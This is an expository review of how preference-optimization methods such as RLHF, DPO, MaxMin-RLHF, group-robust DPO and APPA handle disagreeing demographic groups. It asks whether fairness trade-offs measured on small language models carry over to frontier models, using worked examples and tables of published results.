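# Do Fairness and Pluralism Results from Small Language Models Hold for Frontier Models?

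## Group fairness, pluralism and what it means for a result to transfer

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make a language model serve or represent people whose values differ, instead of fitting it to one averaged preference. Group fairness, a narrower concern within it, is about how well the model serves each of several groups, especially the group it serves worst. Both concerns arise from how language models are trained. After a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, developers train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better. Those people disagree, often along lines of country, age, religion or politics, and the usual training procedure does not use information about who preferred which answer.

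Researchers have proposed training methods that do keep track of groups, but have tested them mostly on models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On such models, raising the worst-served group's score often lowers the average. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, are far larger, and as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, developers have not yet applied pluralistic methods to broadly available models. So the answer for frontier models has to come mainly from related evidence. How useful that evidence is depends on what one expects to carry over.

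### How preference optimization works

Preference optimization means training a model on judgments of which answers people prefer. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model already tuned on good example answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that assigns each answer a single number.

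Training a reward model requires an assumption that links rewards to people's choices. This is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r1 − r2), where r1 and r2 are the answers' rewards and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to increase the reward of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward answers unlike any that people had compared, and the reward model's scores for such answers mean little.

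*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. Under the penalized objective, the best possible model assigns each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by an exponential factor that grows with the answer's reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this formula expresses an answer's reward in terms of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt and so cancels when two answers are compared.

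Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons between answers, using a single classification loss. The loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

RLHF explicitly assigns each answer a single reward, and DPO does so implicitly. Neither method's equations include a variable for the person who compared the answers.

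### Why pooled comparisons favor the majority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model trained on comparisons from several groups targets the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. It also proves a lower bound on how far the fitted reward must be from the reward that would suit one particular group. The bound grows as the group's share falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

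Their experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 play the annotators of two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices correctly 66.8% of the time and the second group's 70.4%. They then made the second group a minority. Accuracy for the minority fell to 48.8% at two to one and 42% at ten to one, while accuracy for the majority was 71.6%. An accuracy of 42% is worse than chance, so the reward model had the minority's preference backwards for many pairs. Most of the drop came in the move from equal groups to two to one. Simulated annotators make the groups more clear-cut than real ones would be, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the usual size of the effect.

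Group shares are only part of the problem, because a comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much they cared. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Ninety percent of people mildly prefer answer 2 (reward 1, against 0.5 for answer 1), while the other ten percent find it offensive (reward −10, against 0.5). Averaged over everyone, answer 1 has a reward of 0.5 and answer 2 has −0.1, so answer 1 should rank first. But the majority picks answer 2 about 62% of the time, so answer 2 wins about 56% of all comparisons and DPO ranks it first.

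The example follows from a general result: DPO orders answers by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. That chance depends on which alternatives are in the data. The same paper gives a real case, a Pew Research Center question put to 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The option with the highest Borda count was only the second or third preference of every political group, and a modest change in how often each alternative appeared changed the winner. This question was selected from a larger set, though the paper reports similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

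Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. They define distortion as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that training delivers. When each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of about β/2 on some populations, where β measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. RLHF and DPO do worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about β, which grows exponentially with β once training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Standard preference optimization therefore does not guarantee a good average, let alone a good result for the smallest group. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, and an ordinary population may lose far less.

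Very little of this depends on model size. Gölz and colleagues assume a model that can produce any distribution of answers and has unlimited comparisons to learn from. Shirali and colleagues likewise stress that the dependence on which alternatives are in the data remains even with infinite data. A larger model that learns from the same pooled comparisons will, if anything, fit the mythical user more exactly.

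Shirali and colleagues argue for maximizing the plain average reward across people instead of the reward of the worst-served group. Their proof relies on the fact that comparisons reveal only differences in reward within a group. Adding 100 to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged but may change which group has the lowest reward. Only weighted sums avoid this problem, which rules out maximizing the minimum. The objection is strong against methods that learn rewards from comparisons alone. It is much weaker against scores that compare a model's answers with a group's survey answers, since those scores have the same scale for every group.

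*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), by contrast, rejects aggregation as the goal. It cites Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting in support, but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to reward models.

A minority group is not necessarily the worst served. In a dialogue experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), average reward scores were negative for the majority and positive for the minority.

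### Three forms of pluralism, on one survey question

A model has more than one way to do right by people who disagree. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, which later work has largely adopted. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

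Under Overton pluralism, the model covers the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A good reply to the question sets out all three positions. The shares only show that each position has real support. Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.

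Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer faithfully from a perspective the user names. For example, a user might ask it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, or to answer as a resident over 65 would. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model has represented the perspective faithfully, because the answer may reflect a stereotype of older residents rather than their actual views.

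A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the same proportions as a population does. If the population splits 50, 30 and 20% on a question, the model's answers over many samples, or the probabilities it assigns to the options, should be close to that split. This form of pluralism requires a definite population to copy, and the model copies common opinions whether or not they are harmful. The forms of pluralism can also conflict, because a model that always lists every position never reproduces the 50–30–20 split.

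In group fairness, most mistakes would come from the choice of population. Wu and Bodhwani show why with a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall population exactly, at 50%. Wu and Bodhwani measure the error by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The overall TVD is 0, but each group's TVD is 0.6. A good fit to a national survey therefore doesn't establish how well a model fits any group within the nation.

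Once each group has its own score, someone must combine them. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas with one adjustable parameter for aversion to inequality. At zero the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as the parameter grows without limit it approaches the minimum, which is the worst group's score. Group-fair preference optimization moves the training objective some way toward that minimum, by training on the worst-served group or by adjusting the groups' weights during training.

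### Small models and frontier models in December 2026

"Small" here means under 5 billion parameters. Standards of size change quickly. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues described their experiments with 7 billion parameters as "large scale". At the other end of the range, Kimi released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in 2026 and described it as still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then the strongest proprietary models. Mistral then released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, on October 29, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

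The size gap depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Kimi K3's model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active ones, because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a small part of the network. K3 is therefore 560 times larger than a 5-billion-parameter model by total parameters, and about 21 times larger by active parameters. Nobody has established which count determines how well a model can serve several groups at once.

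Developers of closed models mostly publish neither. One workaround is to estimate a model's size from its answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this with 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the exact founding year of an organization, which a model can hardly infer and so has to store. According to a summary on longform.social, when the method was calibrated on 89 open models, 68.5% of its estimates fell within a factor of two of the true size and 87.6% within a factor of three. Errors this large would make a comparison between similarly sized models unreliable, but they hardly matter when one model is hundreds of times larger than the other.

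The more common workaround replaces size with a capability score. The research group Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores about 137, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then. In the period Epoch AI examined, which began in January 2026, open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points, or four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 5 points on September 1.

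Because the lag is short, outside researchers with enough computing power could in principle run group-fair training on a model close to the frontier without any closed laboratory's cooperation.

A capability score reflects data, training methods and the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, as well as parameter count, so a trend across capability scores cannot be attributed to size alone. Epoch AI also has much less information on training compute for closed models, and there are more gaps in its evaluations of small models.

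### Persist, shrink and reverse

All three words describe the fairness trade-off at two model sizes. The groups, questions and scoring rule stay the same at both sizes. At each size, one copy of the model is trained with ordinary preference optimization and another with a group-fair method, which should give the second copy a higher worst-group score. The fairness trade-off is the loss in average score that comes with this gain, and it can be interpreted only alongside the gain. For example, a method that lowers the average score by 4 points and raises the worst-group score by 10 loses 0.4 points of average score for each point of worst-group score gained.

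Suppose group-fair training lowers a small model's average score by 0.4 points for each point it adds to the worst-group score. The trade-off persists if a large model loses about 0.4 points or more per point gained. It shrinks if the large model loses less, for example 1 point of average score for a 10-point gain in worst-group score. It reverses if the training raises both scores.

A large model may serve every group well after ordinary training, which leaves almost no room for the group-fair method to improve on it. The loss in average performance then looks tiny and the loss per point gained becomes mostly noise, so a study also has to report the starting gap between groups.

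The other mistake is to attribute a reversal to model size. If a model already has the highest average it can reach, a group-fair method cannot beat it on that measure. When a reversal occurs, ordinary training must have fallen short of that maximum, perhaps because of overfitting or because training on pooled comparisons optimized something other than the average. The offensive-answer example from Shirali and colleagues, which involves no model of any size, illustrates the second cause. Switching to the other answer raises the minority from −10 to 0.5 and the overall average from −0.1 to 0.5, while each person in the majority loses 0.5.

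The size of the trade-off is only one of the results that might transfer. A developer choosing between two training methods needs to know which ranks higher, and that ranking could transfer even if the trade-off were a tenth as large in the frontier model. An auditor deciding where to look first needs to know which groups the model serves badly, and that list could transfer even if the ranking of methods did not.

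The list may not be stable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that scaling does not help all subpopulations at the same rate. In one study it cites, larger models trained on the same amount of data had a wider performance gap between some varieties of English. This finding is about language ability, not opinions or values, so it is a reason for caution more than a basis for prediction.

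This distinction determines what a study can show. An experiment that asks commercial models to answer as members of various groups gives direct evidence about which groups fare badly, a little about the size of the trade-off, and almost none about which training method would work best.

### The part of the trade-off that no model size removes

Some of the conflict between groups is arithmetic. Suppose a model must give one distribution of answers, q, to two groups whose own distributions are p1 and p2. TVD obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between the groups is at most the distance by way of q:

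TVD(p1, p2) ≤ TVD(p1, q) + TVD(q, p2).

The two terms on the right are the model's errors for the two groups. Their sum is at most twice the larger error, so the larger error is at least TVD(p1, p2)/2. The model reaches this bound by answering halfway between the groups.

Suppose the earlier question about car-free streets has a yes-or-no answer. Group A makes up 90% of the population and says yes 80% of the time. Group B says yes 30% of the time. The distance between the two groups' answer distributions is 0.50, so any single distribution will have an error of at least 0.25 for at least one group.

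| What the model does | Share of "yes" | Error for A | Error for B | Average error, weighted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizes the average error | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Matches the whole population | 75% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Minimizes the worst error | 55% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Receives the group label and uses it perfectly | 80% for A, 30% for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring group B gives the lowest average error. Perfect distributional pluralism toward the whole city reduces B's error only from 0.50 to 0.45. Minimizing the worst error halves B's error but makes the average error five times as large.

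As the model's answer moves from A's distribution toward the midpoint, each point of improvement for B lowers the average by 2w − 1 points, where w is the majority's share. When w is 0.9, the average falls by 0.8 points for each point B gains. This rate does not depend on how far apart the groups are, although the total drop in the average does.

With two equal groups, there is no trade-off. The same is true when a study has only two groups and counts each once, regardless of size, because the mean error is 0.25 at every point between them. With three groups, two of which agree, the pair acts as a two-thirds majority and the trade-off is one third. Part of any reported trade-off therefore depends on how the researchers averaged, and studies that average differently are not directly comparable.

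In the last row of the table, the prompt states which group is asking, so the model no longer has to give both groups the same distribution, and the bound disappears. Both errors can then fall to zero at the same time. In practice they do not, because a model may lack the capacity to represent many groups' views on many questions, or may use the label poorly. A small model given the label for group B might still answer yes 60% of the time, an error of 0.30, while a larger one might answer yes 35% of the time, an error of 0.05. Scale can reduce only the errors that come from limited capacity or poor use of the group label.

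The bound applies to one distribution of answers to one prompt. It loosens when a conversation contains hints about who is asking, because these act as a weak label. The bound mostly does not limit Overton pluralism, since one long answer can cover both groups' views, and scoring for coverage then does not lead to a midpoint between them.

In the small-model experiments, it matters whether the model receives the group's identity. If it does, no trade-off is mathematically necessary, and any loss in average score must come from capacity, data or the training procedure, some of which a larger model might well fix. If one set of answers has to serve everybody, groups A and B remain 0.50 apart, so the answers are at least 0.25 away from the views of the worse-served group, whatever the model's size.

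## Training for the worst-served group

The most direct way to help the worst-served group is to change the training objective so that this group's loss counts most. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this with DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, and also put the group's name into every prompt. They called their method GRPO, but that abbreviation now usually means Group-Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm, so "group-robust DPO" is clearer.

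### How group-robust DPO works

The building block is the ordinary DPO loss for one group g, averaged over the comparisons that its members made:

L_g(π) = average of −log σ(β·h), where

h = log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the starting model and β is a constant. Each probability is for an answer to a prompt that names the group. The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Before training, h is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

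Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. Group-robust DPO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over π of [max over g of L_g(π)].

This is hard to optimize in small steps, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Ramesh and colleagues therefore rewrite the maximum as a weighted sum:

min over π of [max over α of Σ α_g · L_g(π)],

where the weights α_g are non-negative and add up to one. The two forms are equal, since the way to make a weighted sum as large as possible is to put all the weight on its largest term. The second form is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the model to make the sum small and the other chooses the weights to make it large. The algorithm alternates between the two players:

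1. Draw a group at random, in proportion to its share of the data. Draw one of its comparisons and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ · N/N_g), where N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the group's own number and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight times N/N_g.

(The published pseudocode leaves out the minus sign in the loss. Taken literally, it would lower the weights of badly served groups.)

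Suppose group A has 80 comparisons and group B has 20. Both weights start at 0.5, and η is 0.1. The model's loss is 0.4 on A's comparisons and 0.9 on B's, and B's loss is higher than before training. If B is drawn, the exponent is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100/20 = 0.45, and B's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Dividing by the new sum, 1.28, gives B a weight of 0.61 and A a weight of 0.39. The gradient step for B's comparison is then multiplied by 0.61 × 5, or about 3. If A is drawn instead, the exponent is only 0.05, A's weight rises to 0.51 after the division, and the multiplier is 0.64.

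The factor N/N_g makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws a small group. In five typical draws, the algorithm picks A four times and B once. The exponents add up to 0.20 for A and 0.45 for B, the same ratio as the groups' losses. A group therefore gains weight because the model serves it badly, regardless of its size.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T as the number of steps T grows. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, which is true when training adjusts only the model's last layer. The proof doesn't cover training that adjusts every layer.

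### The conflict that remains when the prompt names the group

The lower bound on error for a single shared answer does not apply because the prompt names the group. One of the paper's lemmas gives a stronger result. If each group has a fixed reward for every answer and the model can represent any set of answers, the model that does best for each group separately also solves the worst-group problem. Ordinary training and group-robust training then share an optimum, so there is no fairness trade-off.

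A real model falls short of this ideal because it uses the same parameters for every group, so a gradient step that improves the answers for Egypt also changes the answers for Japan a little. Groups also differ in how many comparisons they supply and in how well the starting model already distinguishes their preferred answers from the others.

Size might help here because a larger model has more capacity to keep the groups' answers separate and has usually learned more about each group before preference training begins. It can't supply missing comparisons, though fewer may be enough to train it. The trade-off should shrink as models grow if shared capacity and uneven prior knowledge cause most of it in small models, but it may shrink much less if the cause is a shortage of data.

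Disagreement within a group is a separate problem. Suppose the members of group A agree on 95% of comparisons and the members of group B on only 60%. Even a perfect model then has a loss of about 0.20 for A and 0.67 for B. Neither more training nor a larger model can remove this loss, but the algorithm keeps moving weight to B because of it. If the groups compete for capacity, this makes the model worse for A.

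### Tests on synthetic data and on Gemma-2B

Ramesh and colleagues compared group-robust DPO with plain DPO only on an artificial problem with two groups, eight possible answers and 300 comparisons. In the main tests, averaged over 20 random seeds, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss than plain DPO. It also beat a simpler correction that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size, though the advantage was small when the groups differed only in size. They acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage over ordinary training when the groups are equally large and equally difficult.

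The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. It covered Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular option was the preferred answer, and another option picked at random was the rejected one.

This experiment replaced the DPO loss with the loss from a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO). The IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so it pulls h toward a fixed target, here 50, whereas DPO keeps pushing h up. Over five seeds, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO and ranked more of the worst group's answer pairs correctly. The gap between the best-served and worst-served countries also narrowed.

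The paper presents these results as charts of the worst group and of each country's loss. It doesn't report the average across countries, so readers can't calculate how much the worst group's gain lowered the average score. The authors expect some reduction and warn that the worst-group objective may be too conservative. They propose a mixture, (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the worst loss, but don't settle how to choose χ.

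The two worst-served countries, Groups 2 and 5, were behind before preference optimization began. If the numbering follows the paper's list, these are Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 data points, compared with 376 for India and 309 for China. In that case, a shortage of data would not explain why they were behind. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the base model, which had more trouble distinguishing these two countries' preferred answers from the other answers. A better base model might remove this difficulty, but one experiment on one model isn't enough to establish that it would.

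The setup is also a narrow test of pluralism. If 45% of Japanese respondents choose option A, 40% choose B and 15% choose C, the model learns to put A first for Japan, and the training data does not present B as a minority view worth representing.

### One reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues pursued the same goal with reward models. Their MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, produces a single model that does not receive the group's name, so the lower bound applies to it in full.

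Their bound on the error of a single pooled reward has a counterpart for the finished language model. A model trained on the pooled reward falls short of the best model for a given group by at least an amount that depends on the group's share and distinctiveness in the same way as the first bound. This minimum shrinks as the penalty for leaving the starting model gets stronger, and it contains no term for the number of parameters or comparisons.

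MaxMin-RLHF instead fits several reward models. The data do not have to record who belongs to which group, but someone must choose the number of groups in advance. The procedure assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In tests with two simulated groups, every person was in the right group after the fourth round. Training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and taking a reinforcement-learning step to raise that average. This requires rewards to be comparable between groups, an assumption that Shirali and colleagues reject.

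The smaller experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, to write movie reviews. A simulated majority, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training with a single reward made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. But a review can easily be both, so the two groups' preferences hardly conflicted.

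The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged, from each group's point of view, whether each trained model's answers beat those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. The table gives the trained models' win rates in percent, with the majority group in the skewed data listed first.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups equal | Single reward, groups 10 to 1 |
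|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The middle column is a fairer baseline for MaxMin-RLHF than the single reward trained on 10-to-1 data, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal groups. Compared with the middle column, MaxMin-RLHF raised the worst-group win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points, and raised the average in all three pairs. Compared with the 10-to-1 reward, the minority gained 10 to 15 points and the majority gained slightly, with no apparent trade-off between them.

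These gains are weak evidence about the trade-off. Arithmetic alone predicts no trade-off when two equal groups share one answer, and the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so a difference of one or two points means little. The GPT-2 experiment used different groups, a different task and a different scoring method, so the results for the two model sizes can't be compared.

### Disagreement within one group

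Group-robust DPO and MaxMin-RLHF both treat each group as having one set of preferences. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, addressed disagreement within groups. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B to answer survey questions in free text as people in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa would, with each opinion appearing as often as it does in that country.

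Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, trains the model to first produce a special token for an opinion, such as "somewhat good job", and then a response that expresses it. One part of the loss fits the probabilities of the opinion tokens to the share of survey respondents who hold each opinion. The other is a DPO loss that compares responses only after the opinion is fixed, so the preferences of people with opposite opinions no longer push the same probabilities in opposite directions.

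Plain DPO moved the model's distribution of opinions further from that of Americans. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, where 0 means they are identical.

| Model | After training on example answers | After plain DPO | After Group Distributional Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |

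The order was the same for Pakistan and South Africa. As DPO progressed, the model moved further toward the most common opinions, and its preference for the rarest ones became more negative.

Pythia-2.8B did better than GPT-2 Large with every method, but Yao and colleagues also gave it about 12 times as much American training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone. After plain DPO, the two models were almost equally far from the population, although the larger model had started closer. Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a far more capable model, with five examples in the prompt and no training. Its distance was 0.528, worse than either small model after DPO. The unusual format may account for part of this, since GPT-4o's opinion token matched its own description of the opinion only 43% of the time.

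The method needs a separate model for each group, which is an obvious drawback at frontier scale. It also has no worst-group objective between groups.

### How large the tested models have been

Researchers who went beyond 7 billion parameters mostly dropped the worst-group objective or left the large model untrained. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, did both. They kept Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat unchanged and trained a small six-layer add-on network. The large model turns each question and possible answer into a list of numbers. The add-on uses these lists and a few of a group's known answers to predict how the group would answer new questions.

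On groups absent from its training, the add-on's predictions beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1% for American demographic groups and 8.4% for countries. The large model never changed, so the groups had to share capacity only in the add-on. The result shows that models of 7 and 13 billion parameters contain usable information about many groups, but it does not show that preference training can serve all of them at once.

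*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) applied DPO to seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using balanced subsets of human feedback from different demographic groups. This shows how each group's feedback changes a model, but not what happens when one model has to satisfy all of the groups.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment in which the prompt names the group, in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained four base models on 3,229 American survey questions to predict how each of 22 groups had answered, using the same number of training examples for every group. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the ordered options, to turn the prediction into the real distribution.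 Guessing all options equally often gives an error of 0.178. A fresh sample of respondents from the same group gives 0.031, which is a practical floor.

| Model | Error before training, group named in a question-and-answer prompt | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Training narrowed Llama-3-70B's lead over Llama-2-7B from 0.035 to 0.012 and brought Mistral-7B, the newer 7-billion-parameter model, almost level with the 70-billion-parameter model. On questions from a different survey organization, Llama-3-70B kept a clearer lead over Mistral-7B, 0.096 against 0.115. Even the largest model remained far above the floor. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much training data would bring Mistral-7B down to about 0.07, a larger gain than any difference in model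 size produced on the first set of questions. At least for this task, the amount of training data seems to have limited performance more than model size did.

Training Llama-2-7B closed between 38% and 54% of each group's gap to the floor. In a breakdown by age, education, ideology and party, errors ranged from 0.144 to 0.208 before training and from 0.092 to 0.115 afterward. The worst-served group therefore improved substantially without any special weight in the objective, perhaps because the data were balanced from the start. This is encouraging, but the comparison is with an untrained model rather than one trained with a different objective.

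An older experiment comes closer to measuring the trade-off in a large model. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to write statements that small groups could agree on. Four or five people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a political question. The model used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. The system then chose the statement with the highest predicted agreement, measured either as the group's average or as the score of the person predicted to agree least.

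The choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest of people's actual ratings. In the only comparison where the difference was larger than chance would explain, statements chosen to raise the average rating did better with the least satisfied person than statements chosen to raise the lowest. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already helped the strongest dissenters. Another likely reason is that both rules picked from the same 16 candidates, which limits how much the results can differ. A written statement can also include something for everyone. On 40.8% of the questions that had divided a group, all its members at least slightly agreed with the same statement.

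The worst-off person gained nothing, so the loss per point gained can't be calculated, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trade-off was small or the method was too weak to produce one. The researchers also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version, partly on statements that the large model wrote. The large model won 59.4% of comparisons on average agreement. The researchers did not repeat the test of the two rules on the small model.

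| Work | Largest model | How the model learns about the group | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | 2 billion | Name in the prompt | Yes, in training |
| Yao and colleagues | 2.8 billion | Separate model for each group | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 7 billion | It does not | Yes, in training |
| Zhao and colleagues | 13 billion, unchanged | Examples of the group's answers, given to an add-on | No |
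| *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* | 14 billion | Training on one group's feedback | No |
| Suh and colleagues | 70 billion | Name in the prompt | No |
| Bakker and colleagues | 70 billion | Members' written opinions in the prompt | Only when choosing among finished statements |

In the table, the largest model trained with a worst-group objective has 7 billion parameters, and APPA, a later method with adaptive group weights, was tested only up to 3 billion. Larger tests may exist, particularly inside companies. No experiment in the table applies the same worst-group training to the same groups at two model sizes and reports both the average and the worst score. Even a good result at one size would need repeating on other models. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) optimized prompts instead of training, and none of four significant gains for particular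 groups on Gemma 3 12B reappeared on either of two other models.

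## Adaptive group weights on models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters

APPA (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment), a 2026 method tested on models with 0.6, 2 and 3 billion parameters, comes closest to applying the same group-fair training at several model sizes. Unlike group-robust DPO and MaxMin-RLHF, which optimize for the worst-served group, APPA gives lagging groups more weight while keeping some weight on every other group. In most of the tests, it raised both the average and the worst-group score.

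### Where the rewards come from

APPA uses federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only computed results to a central server. Each participant is a group: a country on GlobalOpinionQA, or an American demographic group on OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions. A round of training has four steps:

1. The server's model answers a batch of survey questions. In the distribution task it gives a probability for each option, and in the ranking task it puts the options in order.
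2. The server sends the questions and answers to every group.
3. Each group compares the answer with a prediction of how its own members would respond, and returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward per answer and updates the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

The predictions in step 3 come from a separate model. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) built it in *PluralLLM* from the add-on network of Zhao and colleagues, which needs only a few of a group's known answers. During training, each group updates its own copy of the model on its own survey data and sends only the new parameters to a server. The server averages these, weighting each group in proportion to its amount of data, and the next round starts from the result. APPA needs such a predictor because no country answered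 all 2,554 questions in GlobalOpinionQA.

### Combining the groups' scores

The server could take the average of the groups' scores or the lowest one. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, studied a family of rules that includes both. They based it on six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. For N groups with scores r_i, the combined reward is

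(1/α) · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(α · r_i)].

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. A very negative α gives the minimum and a very positive one the maximum. For scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the average is 0.70, α = −10 gives 0.67, and the minimum is 0.60.

APPA replaces the single α with a weight for each group, which depends on the group's history. The history h_g is a running average of the group's past scores. It starts at 0 and has a decay of 0.8, which normally means that each round keeps 80% of the old value and takes 20% from the newest score. A reversed softmax then turns histories into weights:

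α_g = exp[(1 − h_g)/T] / Σ exp[(1 − h_k)/T],

where the sum runs over all groups k. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights respond to differences, and APPA sets it to 0.1. Here are the weights for three invented groups:

| Group | History | (1 − h)/0.1 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.70 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.80 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.09 |

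Each 0.1 of lag multiplies a group's weight by about 2.7 before the division. When the groups are close together, the weights are nearly equal. For example, histories of 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85 give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

The combined reward is log[(1/N) · Σ exp(α_g · r_g)]. If each group's current score equals its historical score, A has 72% of the influence on the next update, B has 21% and C has 7%. Under the minimum rule, A would have all of it.

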